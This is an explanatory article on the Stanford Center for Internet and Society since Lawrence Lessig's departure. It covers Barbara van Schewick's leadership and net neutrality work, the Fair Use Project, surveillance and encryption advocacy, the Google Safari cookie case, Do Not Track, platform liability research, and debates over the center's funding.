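# The Stanford Center for Internet and Society since Lawrence Lessig: leadership, programs and work on AI

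## What is the center, and who has led it since Lessig left?

The Center for Internet and Society (CIS) is a technology law and policy program at Stanford Law School. The law professor Lawrence Lessig founded it in 2000. Barbara van Schewick, a computer scientist and Stanford law professor, has directed it since Lessig left for Harvard in 2009. The center is part of the law school's Program in Law, Science and Technology and has no connection with the similarly named centers at Harvard and in India.

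The center's *About Us* page describes it as a "public interest" program that brings scholars together with legislators, programmers and security researchers. They study how law and new technology affect each other, and when the result helps or harms public goods such as free speech, privacy and scientific inquiry. The center wants decision makers to design both technology and law "as a means to further democratic values". The wording has changed little since January 2009, with two exceptions. Innovation has been added to the list of public goods, and legal representation is no longer among the services listed. The 2009 version offered it through the center and the Cyberlaw Clinic, a course in which Stanford law students took on real clients. The current page lists educational material, policy analysis and public events.

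Lawsuits mattered a great deal at the start. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in January 2001, in a notice that the center reposted as *Rights Advocate Starts Stanford Tech Law Center* (2001), that Lessig had started "a center on technology litigation". Lessig had earlier headed a similar center at Harvard, and represented the website operator Eric Eldred in a challenge to the 1998 act of Congress that lengthened copyright terms. (Stanford's own pages disagree on whether the center dates from 2000 or 2001. The earlier year fits better, since the first research fellow arrived in August 2000.)

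Under Lessig, executive director Jennifer Granick ran the center day to day, according to Stanford CIS's *Overview of Center Operations* (2002). Granick, a lawyer known for defending computer hackers, also taught the clinic, while an associate director, Lauren Gelman, headed research. Stanford later called Granick the "founding executive director" and dated her tenure from 2001 to 2007. That account is slightly too simple, because about a year after the center opened, the higher-education site DiverseEducation.com reported in *Internet Law Pioneer to Head Stanford Center* that the job had gone to John Place, formerly Yahoo's general counsel. Gelman became executive director in September 2007, according to Stanford Law School (2007).

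### Lessig leaves, and van Schewick takes over

On December 12, 2008, Harvard Law School announced that Lessig would join its faculty and direct the university's Edmond J. Safra Foundation Center for Ethics, starting in the summer of 2009. Lessig explained the move on the blog of the technology investor Joi Ito. About a year earlier, Lessig had turned from "free culture", the campaign against overreaching copyright, to what he called "corruption". He used the word for institutions that need the public's trust and weaken it by depending on money in the wrong way, not for bribery. His examples were medical researchers paid by the companies whose drugs they review, legal academics paid for policy advice by the bodies it affects, and members of Congress who can think of little except fundraising.

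Lessig had come to think the subject was too big for one academic, or for "even five books". Harvard offered him a five-year project with scholars from many disciplines, and he accepted. The center's founder thus left to work on a different subject. Nothing in his message suggests a quarrel with Stanford or the center, and he wrote that he was "endlessly proud" of the center. He did not mention a successor.

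Van Schewick grew up in Germany, the daughter of a judge on one of the country's highest courts, and got her first computer about two years before she finished school in 1992. She wanted to study both law and computing. "Most people thought I was crazy," she recalled in a profile that Stanford Law School published when she joined its faculty. She studied law at the Free University of Berlin and, at the same time, computer science at the Technical University of Berlin, and earned a doctorate in computer science.

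According to a Stanford University biography, she was the center's first residential fellow, from August 2000 to November 2001, and later a nonresidential fellow while she worked as a senior researcher in Berlin. She joined the Stanford law faculty in 2007. By then she was becoming known for her work on network neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or favor particular traffic.

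The available accounts date van Schewick's appointment as sole director only to Lessig's departure. She was already co-director in April 2008, eight months before Lessig announced the move, when van Schewick (2008) told federal regulators in *Oral Testimony at the Federal Communications Commission's Second Public En Banc Hearing*, "Together with Larry Lessig, I co-direct the Center". A job advert that Farber (2009) forwarded to a mailing list as *SLS : Architecture and Public Policy Project Research Fellow* still gave her title as "Faculty Co-Director" on May 15, 2009. Stanford CDDRL's *The FCC's Open Internet Proceeding* (2010) lists her as "Faculty Director" for a talk at another Stanford center on February 4, 2010. The change therefore came between those two dates, most likely in the summer of 2009. There may have been no new appointment, and she may simply have become sole director when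 Lessig left.

The center's executive director left at almost the same time as Lessig. In the author's note to her law review article, *Privacy, Free Speech, and "Blurry-Edged" Social Networks*, Gelman (2009) says she held the post until June 2009, the month Lessig planned to drive east. She later founded BlurryEdge Strategies, a San Francisco firm that advises technology companies on law and strategy.

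Probably no one replaced her. A staff list from about mid-2012 includes an associate director, Elaine Adolfo, but no executive director for the whole center. When the center advertised for a head of privacy work that year, in *Center for Internet and Society Privacy Director*, it expected the new hire to manage the budget with the associate director. But in a later, undated advert for a consumer privacy director, the center gave the same budget duty to an unnamed "executive director". The center may have revived the title for a while, or someone may have used it loosely for Adolfo's job. The center's current page lists Adolfo as associate director.

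### Who works for the center, and on what terms

The center's website lists dozens of people, most of whom do not work there. A person's role determines what their listing shows about the center's own activity.

The faculty director, van Schewick, is a Stanford law professor. The law school pays her salary, research support and most of her travel from its general budget, so her position does not depend on the center's grants and gifts. The center describes its research as following "faculty interest, initiative, and direction", which leaves much of the choice of subjects to the faculty director. But she could publish on a subject for years without the center hiring anyone to work on it.

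Program directors are salaried specialists, each in charge of one subject. The first advert for a program director, *CIS is Hiring* (2006), was for the Fair Use Project, which went to court to defend the right to reuse parts of copyrighted works without permission. The center wanted a lawyer with three to five years of civil litigation experience to set the project's goals with the faculty director, lead its cases, manage its budget and supervise fellows and students. The contract was for twelve months and could be renewed.

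The 2012 privacy post had broader duties and a longer term of two years, with renewal depending on "mutual interest and funding". It covered the research agenda, hiring, the press and original research, with the option of teaching a class. The holder also had to seek funding and help write the proposals.

Such an appointment is the best evidence that the center has taken up a subject as its own. But the commitment is for a year or two, and the director is partly responsible for finding the money to keep the program going. A program can easily end when its director leaves. The lack of a director is weaker evidence that the center hasn't taken up a subject, because work sometimes started before anyone was in charge of it. The center's initiative on intermediary liability, the law on when platforms are liable for what their users post, was two years old when the law school appointed Daphne Keller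 to lead it, according to Stanford Law School's *New Director for CIS Intermediary Liability Project*.

Residential fellows are researchers or young lawyers whom the center employs for a limited time, about a year, usually to work on a project that somebody else leads. The early ones worked on the center's lawsuits. In the spring of 2009 the center was looking for a fellow for van Schewick's Architecture and Public Policy Project, on how network design shapes economic and political life and what the law should do about it. In *Apply Now*, Avila (2009) described a twelve-month position with salary and benefits, renewable if there was money. The fellow would write publishable articles and help with grant applications for the center's work in the area. Candidates could come from law, engineering, economics or several other fields.

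The center's affiliates, whom it calls affiliate scholars or non-residential fellows, are outside scholars and lawyers whose main jobs are elsewhere. Stanford CIS's *People* page listed 60 of them in July 2026. The center credits them with "critical contributions", and some post on its website, but their topics follow from their own careers and employers. For example, Riana Pfefferkorn is listed as a non-residential fellow. In a post on the center's site, *New Role at Stanford*, Pfefferkorn (2024) reported that she had left the Stanford Internet Observatory for a policy fellowship at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where she would spend more of her time on AI. The observatory and the institute are both separate from the center, but a reader who found the post on the center's site could easily attribute her AI research to the center.

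The list also includes many former staff, such as Granick, Keller and several past residential fellows, so a familiar name and subject may be left over from a program that has closed.

### The staff in 2009 and in 2012

Two staff lists show who worked at the center in van Schewick's first years. One is the center's own page from January 2009. The other, *Center for Internet & Society (CIS)*, survives as an undated copy on the website of the trade group Silicon Valley Robotics. The copy is probably from mid-2012. It lists Granick as director of civil liberties, a job she took up in June 2012, and still lists Ryan Calo as director of privacy and robotics, though the center wanted a new privacy director in place that fall.

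| Area | January 2009 | About mid-2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the center | Lawrence Lessig, founder and director | Barbara van Schewick, faculty director |
| Center-wide management | Lauren Gelman, executive director | Elaine Adolfo, associate director |
| Fair Use Project | Anthony Falzone, executive director | Anthony Falzone, executive director; Julie Ahrens, associate director; Daniel Nazer, residential fellow |
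| Civil liberties | none listed | Jennifer Granick, director |
| Privacy and robotics | none listed | Ryan Calo, director; Aleecia McDonald, residential fellow, Consumer Privacy Project |
| Joint post with the Center for Automotive Research at Stanford | none listed | Bryant Walker Smith, residential fellow |
| Legal assistant | Amanda Smith | Amanda Smith |

The staff grew by less than the listed increase from four to ten in three and a half years, because the 2009 list is incomplete. It omits the residential fellows and van Schewick, who had been co-director since at least the previous April. In a February 2009 advert, *CIS is hiring a Summer Intern!*, Granick (2009) told law students that they would work with "the Center's residential fellows", so there were at least two. Including them and van Schewick, the center had at least seven people before Lessig left.

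The change in those people's jobs is clearer. In January 2009 only fair use had a salaried head. Granick's advert also mentions a Consumer Privacy Project, but the list shows no director for it. By mid-2012 fair use, civil liberties, and privacy and robotics each had a director, and two of the three also had a residential fellow. The center seems to have moved from a litigation project built around Lessig's cause toward separate subject areas under van Schewick. Nobody on the 2012 list has a post in network architecture or network neutrality, her own subject, which she covered herself. No title on either list mentions artificial intelligence. The closest are Calo's robotics brief and Bryant Walker Smith's post with the automotive researchers.

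The law school presented all this as expansion. Its May 2012 announcement of Granick's return, *Jennifer Granick to Direct New Civil Liberties Initiative at Stanford Law School* (2012), quoted the dean, Larry Kramer, on "a new stage of growth". Granick was to work on cybersecurity, national security, government surveillance and free speech. She came from private practice and had earlier spent three years as civil liberties director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Of the ten people on the 2012 list, only van Schewick and Adolfo are still on staff. Granick, Calo and Bryant Walker Smith are now affiliates.

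## What became of its work on network neutrality, copyright and surveillance?

In 2009 the center was already working on network neutrality and copyright, and its Cyberlaw Clinic had defended hackers and security researchers. Only the network neutrality work clearly continues today. Van Schewick does it herself on a professor's salary, while the work on copyright and surveillance depended on staff who have left.

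### Van Schewick's case for network neutrality

Van Schewick (2010) argued in *Internet Architecture and Innovation* that so many new applications appeared on the internet because of technical choices engineers made early in its history. An application here is anything that runs over the network, such as email, a search engine or video calls.

The main choice was the end-to-end design, in which the network only moves data and the computers at its edges do nearly everything else. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark named the principle in the early 1980s. Van Schewick noticed that they later changed it without drawing attention to the change. Their first version allowed a function inside the network if the network could carry it out completely and correctly, and sometimes allowed a partial version that improved performance. The later version, which she calls the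 broad one, also requires that every application using the network need the function. Under this version, a feature that speeds up web pages but does nothing for phone calls belongs on the computers at the edges.

In *Generative End Hosts vs. Generative Networks?*, van Schewick (2010) calls a network built this way "application-blind". Its owner can't see which applications people are using, so it can't favor any of them. New applications are also cheap to launch, because nobody has to alter the network or ask its owner for permission.

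Low costs let more people try new ideas. In an article on the book, Stanford Law School used Google as the example. Its founders, two Stanford PhD students, could not find a buyer for their search technology or raise venture capital, so they developed it with little money. If internet providers had charged them an access fee, a payment for the right to reach each provider's customers, they would probably have had to stop. Van Schewick doesn't expect large companies to fill such gaps, because they look for different products. For example, eBay and Craigslist transformed classified advertising, rather than the newspapers that depended on it for revenue. If providers can charge fees or discriminate, innovation shifts toward people who already have money or the provider's approval.

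Van Schewick gives several reasons why such a provider often doesn't lose annoyed customers to competitors. Switching is a nuisance, and after years of mergers a provider may cover such a large territory that customers can't escape it even by moving house. A provider can also slow an application down instead of blocking it, which customers are less likely to notice. Networks once couldn't identify applications, but by 2010 many had equipment for deep packet inspection, which does so by looking inside the data.

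An internet provider can favor an application without blocking or slowing its rivals by zero-rating it, which means leaving its data out of the customer's monthly cap. If the cap is 10 gigabytes and an hour of video uses one, a customer can watch an independent video service for at most ten hours a month but can watch the provider's own zero-rated service without limit. A start-up with a better service has to persuade people to use up their data on it, or buy the same exemption if the provider sells one. AT&T and Verizon both zero-rated their own video apps. They stopped promptly once California could enforce its network neutrality law, according to *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026).

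### The objections

The providers' main counterargument is that the rules forbid useful deals in order to prevent a harm that has hardly occurred. In *Innovation Spillovers and the Dirt Road Fallacy*, the economists Gregory Sidak and David Teece argued that barring a video company from paying for better delivery holds back innovation both inside the network and at its edges. They called the feared harms theoretical and said they had "not materialized in more than a decade of real-world experience".

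That was too strong even then. In 2007 the Associated Press caught Comcast interfering with the file-sharing application BitTorrent, and van Schewick took part in the effort by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, to stop it. Her broader reply is that the fear of discrimination was already holding innovation back, which she concluded from her research and her conversations with founders and venture capitalists. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the applications that people never built.

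In a 2012 paper on what a non-discrimination rule should look like, she would let internet providers sell better quality of service for applications that need it, as long as customers choose which applications get it and application makers don't pay.

The law professor Adam Candeub instead criticized the book's economics in *An End to End-to-End?* (2012), a review essay. He accepted that some economic models favor regulation, but objected that the models are ambiguous and that van Schewick too often used anecdotes where she needed data to choose between them. He also pointed out that the end-to-end design has drawbacks. The old telephone network offered better security and more reliable quality than the internet, although only the phone company could add a service such as voicemail. Candeub's objection about evidence has merit, because the stories of Google and eBay are good evidence that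 cheap entry mattered to some important companies, but they don't show how much innovation an access fee would prevent.

### Her part in the rules, and what happened to them

The FCC "relied heavily" on van Schewick's work in its network neutrality orders of 2010, 2015 and 2024, according to her biography on the center's site. Candeub, who disliked her book, also wrote that the FCC cited and relied on her in the 2010 order. The FCC judged in that order that a provider could probably treat traffic differently if it did not single out particular uses, which is close to van Schewick's own test.

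In January 2014 a federal appeals court threw out most of the 2010 order, because the FCC had imposed the duties of a phone company on businesses it did not classify as phone companies. The FCC fixed this in 2015 by reclassifying broadband, and passed stronger rules that also covered mobile service. The same court upheld them, but a new FCC majority repealed them in 2017.

Van Schewick's influence is easiest to see in the FCC's 2024 network neutrality order. The FCC's draft that April banned providers from slowing applications down but left room for them to speed up chosen kinds of applications. She objected publicly that this would allow fast lanes. The FCC stated in the final text that speeding up some applications could count as illegally degrading the rest. Other advocates had made the same objection, so she was not solely responsible for the change. The law school also listed a policy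 course she taught in which students could take part in the FCC's proceeding.

The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules on January 2, 2025, before they ever took effect. It held that broadband is an "information service" under federal law, a category that the FCC cannot regulate like telephone service. The Supreme Court had told judges six months earlier to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the FCC's view carried little weight. Unless the Supreme Court disagrees with the ruling, restoring the federal rules would take an act of Congress.

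Her work has lasted better at the state level than at the federal level. She was lead technical advisor on California's 2018 law, which restored within the state all the net neutrality protections the FCC had dropped the year before, and she testified at every hearing on the bill. When providers claimed that federal policy overrode the state law, she filed briefs defending it, and federal courts upheld it three times.

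She called for amendments to Europe's network neutrality law, but the European Parliament rejected them and passed the law in October 2015. She then turned to the guidelines for national regulators on applying the law. Her biography credits her with shaping those guidelines, including a 2022 update that banned harmful zero-rating, and with shaping zero-rating decisions in India and Canada. The evidence for her role abroad is weaker because it comes mostly from that biography.

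### California's law and the $1.42 billion

The latest threat to California's law comes from a federal grant. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), worth about $42 billion, to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) distributes the money. In November 2025 it added a grant term, Condition 50, that requires states to stop enforcing certain broadband laws against the providers the program funds.

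On August 31, 2026, NTIA awarded California $1.42 billion to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. The state's original allocation was $1.86 billion, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026), and the agency counts the difference as a saving for taxpayers.

Condition 50 would bind California for 14 years. In her September post, van Schewick explained that it covers all broadband that a funded provider sells anywhere in the state, including mobile service, not just the new connections. It also covers laws that California has not yet passed, a reading that Dayen (2026) shared in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX would get about 69% of the money. A provider's protection doesn't depend on the size of its grant, so California could no longer enforce these laws even against SpaceX's Starlink, which would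 receive only $22 million.

State rules besides network neutrality are also at stake. When Verizon bought the provider Frontier, California required it to offer a $20-a-month plan to low-income customers, for which an estimated 5.8 million households qualify. After Verizon slowed Santa Clara County firefighters' connections during a huge wildfire, the state passed a law in 2019 that bans mobile providers from doing this to emergency workers. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. NTIA argues that state rules of this kind threaten providers' finances and the building of new networks.

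Van Schewick wanted California to challenge the condition in court before it signed anything. Hearn (2026) reported in *Throw it Back?* that she urged Governor Gavin Newsom not to accept the money as the November 1 deadline approached. California was the last state to accept it. In a letter dated November 2, the state's utilities commission accepted the award but reserved its legal objections. It said it could not waive duties imposed by state law or make promises for other state authorities that enforce that law. The commission also held back its contracts with the providers until the two sides settle their disagreements.

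NTIA replied that "the terms and conditions of the award constitute the entire agreement", according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). In comments to Ars Technica, van Schewick said California can still raise its objections later, but the grant's terms stay as they were despite the letter. Neenan (2026) reported on November 5, in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, that the Trump administration was giving the state's concerns little weight. California still has its net neutrality law but may have signed away the power to enforce it against its largest providers. If neither side gives way, a court will probably have to decide.

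### Copyright and the Fair Use Project

The center started the Fair Use Project in 2006. One early client was Carol Shloss, a literary scholar who wanted to publish material she had cut from a book about James Joyce's daughter after the Joyce estate objected. The estate settled in 2007, let her publish the material, and in 2009 agreed to pay $240,000 toward her legal costs.

The project's biggest case, which concerned the public domain rather than fair use, reached the Supreme Court after van Schewick took over. Lawrence Golan, a conductor in Denver, performed works by foreign composers such as Shostakovich that had no copyright in the United States. In 1994, to comply with an international agreement, Congress gave American copyright to many foreign works that were still under copyright in their home countries. Orchestras that had played this music freely now had to pay for it. Golan and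 others sued in 2001, arguing that Congress could not take works back out of the public domain and that the law violated their freedom of speech.

A trial judge accepted the free speech argument in 2009, but an appeals court reversed the decision. Anthony Falzone, the project's executive director, argued the case, *Golan v. Holder*, before the Supreme Court in October 2011. He lost by six votes to two in January 2012, when the Court held that neither the Constitution's copyright clause nor the First Amendment prevents Congress from restoring copyright to works in the public domain.

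Falzone left for the image-sharing company Pinterest within about a year of the ruling and became deputy general counsel there. His associate director, Julie Ahrens, later headed the center's copyright work. It is unclear when she left or when the project formally ended, and the center does not seem to have publicly explained why it ended. The simplest explanation is that the work stopped after its lawyers left and nobody replaced them. The center hired for this project on renewable twelve-month contracts, so it could let the work lapse without deciding to close it.

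The Cyberlaw Clinic's clients had included people who modified their phones and game consoles, and people who demonstrated flaws in airport security. The clinic had probably ended by 2012. Stanford CIS's *Jennifer Granick to Direct New Civil Liberties Initiative* (2012) mentions it only as part of Granick's past, and describes research and policy analysis for law students at the center but no work for clients. In 2013 the law school opened a separate clinic on intellectual property and innovation under Phil Malone, who had run Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. Students could again represent clients on similar subjects, though no longer through the center. It is uncertain whether the law school planned the new clinic as a replacement.

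### Surveillance and encryption

Jennifer Granick returned as director of civil liberties in June 2012. In January 2013 the programmer Aaron Swartz killed himself while facing federal charges for downloading millions of academic articles. Prosecutors had charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. Granick criticized the prosecution and called for reform of the law. She mainly objected that "authorization" was so vague that prosecutors could treat breaking a website's rules as a crime. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, years after she had left the center.

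In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Later that month Granick and the law professor Christopher Sprigman argued in a New York Times article, *The Criminal N.S.A.*, that this was illegal. The statute allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and they argued that everyone's calls could not all be relevant. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in May 2015, in a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Congress ended the bulk program the next month. Granick published a book on the subject, *American Spies*, in early 2017 and joined the ACLU later that year as its surveillance and cybersecurity counsel.

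Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who had joined the center in late 2015 as its cryptography fellow, carried on part of this work. She studied compelled decryption, in which the government forces someone to unlock encrypted data. She was particularly interested in what the government could demand from the companies that provide the encryption.

In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing an iPhone's passcode, so that the FBI could get into a phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Granick and Pfefferkorn filed a brief for a group of security experts, who warned that Apple could lose control of the software and that other governments would ask for it too. The experts also feared that people would stop trusting security updates if a court could order a company to weaken its own products. The FBI got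 into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether a judge could give Apple such an order.

That September the two petitioned a federal court in northern California to unseal old surveillance orders, but the court refused. They wanted to find out how often judges had made companies help investigators in secret.

Pfefferkorn stayed on after Granick left and became associate director of surveillance and cybersecurity. Her 2018 paper, *The Risks of "Responsible Encryption"*, responded to a Justice Department proposal that companies keep a way to unlock their customers' data for police with a warrant. She argued that if police used the key often, many employees would need access to it, giving thieves and foreign governments more chances to steal it. Criminals could also switch to foreign or free software without such a key, leaving ordinary users with the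 less secure products. Around the end of 2020 she moved to the Stanford Internet Observatory, and the center does not seem to have hired anyone to continue the program.

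## What did it add on privacy and platform liability, and did its funding affect the work?

Granick and Pfefferkorn worked on government surveillance, while the center's privacy program dealt mainly with companies that track people online to sell advertising. A student produced the program's best-known result, which led to a record fine for Google, one of the center's main donors.

### Google and the Safari cookies

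Jonathan Mayer was studying law and computer science at Stanford and held a student fellowship at the center. In *Safari Trackers* (2012), a post on his blog Web Policy, he reported that Google and three smaller advertising companies were getting around a privacy setting in Safari, Apple's web browser.

The setting concerned cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer and reads on later visits. A company with ads on thousands of sites can use a cookie to recognize the same person on all of them. Safari was the only major browser that blocked third-party cookies by default, meaning cookies from any site other than the one in the address bar. But Apple let a third party set a cookie if the user had submitted a form to it or if the browser already held one of its cookies.

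Google used both exceptions. It wanted to personalize ads for people logged in to their Google accounts, so it needed to identify them on doubleclick.net, its advertising domain. Google's server set a cookie directly in other browsers, but it sent Safari an invisible page containing an empty form and code that submitted the form without the user doing anything. Safari then accepted the cookie. Once doubleclick.net had one cookie in place, it could also set the one Google used to track people for ordinary advertising. Mayer tested 400 browser identifications to confirm that Google's server treated Safari as a special case. He found the underlying mechanism on the home pages of 39 of the 500 most popular sites in the United States.

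Google replied that it had used "known Safari functionality" to provide features that signed-in users had turned on, and that it had not expected other cookies to be set as a result. Mayer (2012) answered on the center's site that the code affected everyone, with or without a Google account, and that Google turned the feature on by default for new users.

In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, which the FTC (2012), the US consumer protection agency, called the largest penalty it had obtained for a violation of one of its orders. The penalty was for misleading Safari users rather than for tracking as such. Google had told them on a help page that the browser's default setting had the same effect as opting out of its advertising cookie. That was untrue, and Google had promised in an earlier settlement over its social network Buzz not to mislead people about their control over their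 data. Without the help page and the earlier settlement, Google might have paid nothing for the same code. Google did not admit liability.

### Do Not Track and the Cookie Clearinghouse

Mayer had also helped develop Do Not Track, a way for people to tell websites that they did not want to be tracked. In *No Surprise, CIS Reliably Sides With Users*, Granick credits Mayer and Arvind Narayanan, a junior affiliate scholar, with a large part in the proposal.

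When a user turned on Do Not Track, the browser added "DNT: 1" to each request it sent. The signal worked only if the site complied, because it blocked nothing itself. The final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), required browsers to leave the setting off until the user made a choice. It left separate rules to define how a site had to respond to the signal.

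The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group in 2011 to work out the signal and the rules. Aleecia McDonald co-chaired it, first while working on privacy at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and then as a residential fellow at the center. The center promoted her to director of privacy in December 2012, according to Stanford CIS's *Aleecia McDonald Appointed Director of Privacy* (2012).

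The group could not agree on what "do not track" should mean. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most data about people's browsing, while advertisers were more willing to stop targeting ads than to stop collecting data. Microsoft deepened the dispute in 2012 when it announced that its browser would turn the signal on by default, because advertisers could then argue that the signal no longer expressed a user's choice. In September 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main representative, quit the group. The W3C continued the effort, but Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that even Peter Swire, who had just left as co-chair, doubted it would succeed.

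No federal law required companies to honor the signal, and those that did stood to lose advertising revenue to competitors that ignored it. Many news sites also depended on that revenue (University of Oxford, 2020). The W3C closed the group in January 2019. In the closing notice, Jia (2019) explained that "adoption has not proceeded". Apple removed the signal from Safari the next month. By then, trackers could use the setting to help tell one browser from another. The idea did better once it had legal backing, and California now requires many businesses to honor a similar signal, the Global Privacy Control.

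While the talks were failing, McDonald tried a method that did not need the advertisers' consent. In June 2013 she launched the Cookie Clearinghouse, which would publish one list of cookies for browsers to allow and another of cookies to block. Its advisory board included the browser companies Mozilla and Opera, according to the center's press release (reposted by PogoWasRight, 2013). Companies on the block list could ask for corrections, and browser makers could decide whether to use the lists. Mayer had already written code for Firefox that copied Safari's simple rule for blocking cookies, but that rule blocks some harmless cookies and lets some trackers through. The lists were meant to handle those cases.

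No major browser seems to have adopted the lists. Firefox started blocking known trackers by default in 2019, but it used a list from another organization, Disconnect. The privacy program exposed a serious abuse and helped start a debate, but the tools it proposed did not become standard.

By May 2018 the center had split its privacy work between two people. Albert Gidari, consulting director of privacy, worked on government surveillance and cross-border requests for data. Stanford Law School (2018) announced Jennifer King as director of consumer privacy. King, who has since moved to HAI, studied what people understand about their privacy on social media, phones and connected devices, whereas McDonald and Mayer had worked on browsers.

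### Keller's argument about platform liability

The center began its work on intermediary liability around 2013. Giancarlo Frosio, an early fellow in the program, led the World Intermediary Liability Map, an online guide to the relevant laws, bills and court decisions in dozens of countries. Luiz Fernando Moncau, a Brazilian lawyer, later worked on it as a fellow. The map and Daphne Keller's writing were the program's main output.

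A guide was useful because the rules differ so much from place to place. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, though copyright has separate rules. In the European Union, a platform can become liable if it learns that a post is illegal and leaves it up.

Keller arrived in September 2015 from Google, where she had been an associate general counsel. According to Stanford Law School, she had spent ten years dealing with legal demands to remove content. Her main argument is that the cheapest policy for a company receiving such demands is to delete nearly everything that anyone complains about. The company may face a lawsuit or a fine if it leaves up an illegal post, but it loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful one, because a single post earns very little and the person who wrote it can rarely sue. Checking whether a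 post is legal takes a lawyer's time, and the company often can't know the facts, such as whether an accusation is true.

Keller argues that a duty to look for illegal posts in advance would make this worse, because large platforms could only carry it out with automated filters. A filter can recognize a clip from a terrorist video but may not be able to distinguish a recruiter's post from a journalist's. Granick made an early version of the argument in 2012, when she warned that Facebook would program machines to "auto-delete anything that might be suspicious".

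Keller collected studies of such over-removal on the center's site. In 2004 the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom posted a text from 1871, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers, then complained about it in the name of a fictitious rights holder. Seven providers took it down. In India, Rishabh Dara sent faulty complaints to seven companies in 2011, and six removed more than they had to. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample from more than 100 million copyright removal requests and found that about 4% were aimed at the wrong material and more than a quarter were questionable in other ways. But this study counted doubtful requests, some of which the platforms may have refused.

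The best reply comes from the law professor Danielle Citron, who has been an affiliate of the center, and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution. They argued in 2017 that broad immunity also reduces speech, because threats and harassment drive people offline, and that studies of wrongly deleted posts cannot measure this loss. They would protect a platform only if it took reasonable steps against illegal uses of its service. A court would judge the company's general practices, so a single missed post would not make it liable, which removes much of the pressure to delete after every complaint.

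The weakness of their proposal is that nobody knows in advance what a court will call reasonable, and a small company may not be able to afford a court case to find out. When Congress removed part of the immunity in 2018 to fight sex trafficking, Craigslist closed its American personal ads rather than risk the whole site. There is good evidence that platforms delete lawful posts when a complaint carries a legal threat. But the studies did not measure the harm that liability prevents, so they don't show whether the loss of lawful posts outweighs it.

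### The donors

Keller's conclusions suited Google, which had employed her and was still funding the center. Stanford CIS has rules meant to keep such money from affecting its work. All donors give unrestricted gifts, so the center does not owe them any particular research, and it refuses support that would limit its freedom. It spends foundation grants according to the budget in the application.

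The center also publishes a list of its donors, with the year of each one's latest gift. The list includes cy pres awards, which are class-action settlement money given to a related cause because distributing it to the class members is impractical.

| Type of funding | Source and year of latest gift, grant or award |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Facebook (2019); Google, Microsoft (2018) |
| Foundations, government and Stanford | Knight Foundation (2019); MacArthur Foundation, National Science Foundation, New Venture Fund, Stanford Cyber Initiative (2016); Rose Foundation (2010) |
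| Car industry, including an insurer | Hyundai (2015); Volkswagen/Audi (2014); BMW, Bosch, Daimler, Nissan, State Farm, Toyota, Volvo (2013) |
| Internet industry groups | California I.S.P. Association, National Internet Alliance (2010) |
| Cy pres awards, by company sued | Google over Buzz, Netflix, Quantcast and Clearspring (2011); Google over search terms (2013); MyTechHelp (2015); Facebook (2016); Ashley Madison (2018) |

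The carmakers' gifts coincided with a program on automated driving. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much the center depended on any donor. *Opening Brief of Appellants Theodore H. Frank and Melissa Holyoak* (Frank and Schulman, 2015) stated that Google had provided most of the center's funding in some years. The brief opposed an award to the center and relied on a magazine article for this claim, so the claim needs better support.

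The list includes no gifts after 2019. The center may have stopped receiving gifts as its staff left, which would fit the heading "Past Donors", or the list may be out of date. It still includes the 2013 award from the lawsuit over Google search terms, though a new settlement has since replaced the settlement that provided that award.

### The ProPublica dispute

That award also led to the sharpest public dispute about the center's money. Google users had sued the company for passing their search terms to the websites they clicked on. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million, of which about $5.3 million was to go to six organizations for work on internet privacy. The center's share of that $5.3 million was 16%, or about $850,000.

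When the center applied for settlement money from Google in early 2014, it had to explain why it should get the money from a company that already funded it. Granick, who drafted the application, wrote that since 2013 Google's funding was "specifically designated not be used for CIS's privacy work".

ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported on September 23, 2014 that Stanford had promised not to use Google money for privacy research. It noted that the center's privacy work had recently hurt Google, but Stanford and Google denied any connection between that work and the promise. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, called the restriction "fairly unusual and kind of glaring". Cary Nelson, a former president of the American Association of University Professors, said he would not work under it.

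Granick replied the same day that the designation was an internal budgeting matter. She said the earlier Google money had run out in 2013 and the center had other funds for consumer privacy, so it had asked Google to support other projects. Grimmelmann then read the application and withdrew his criticism. In *Stanford, Google, Privacy, Money, Ethics* (2014), he concluded that the center had made no such promise and apologized for commenting on a document he had not seen. He still thought the center should not have applied for the settlement money.

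Van Schewick denied the report the next day. She told The Stanford Daily (*Law School refutes accusation that it segregates Google funding from privacy research*, 2014) that Google-funded researchers were free to work on any subject, including privacy. On September 25 ProPublica added that Granick had admitted her sentence was "not in line with our actual policies" and said she did not know why she had phrased it that way. Mayer and McDonald both said nobody had restricted their research.

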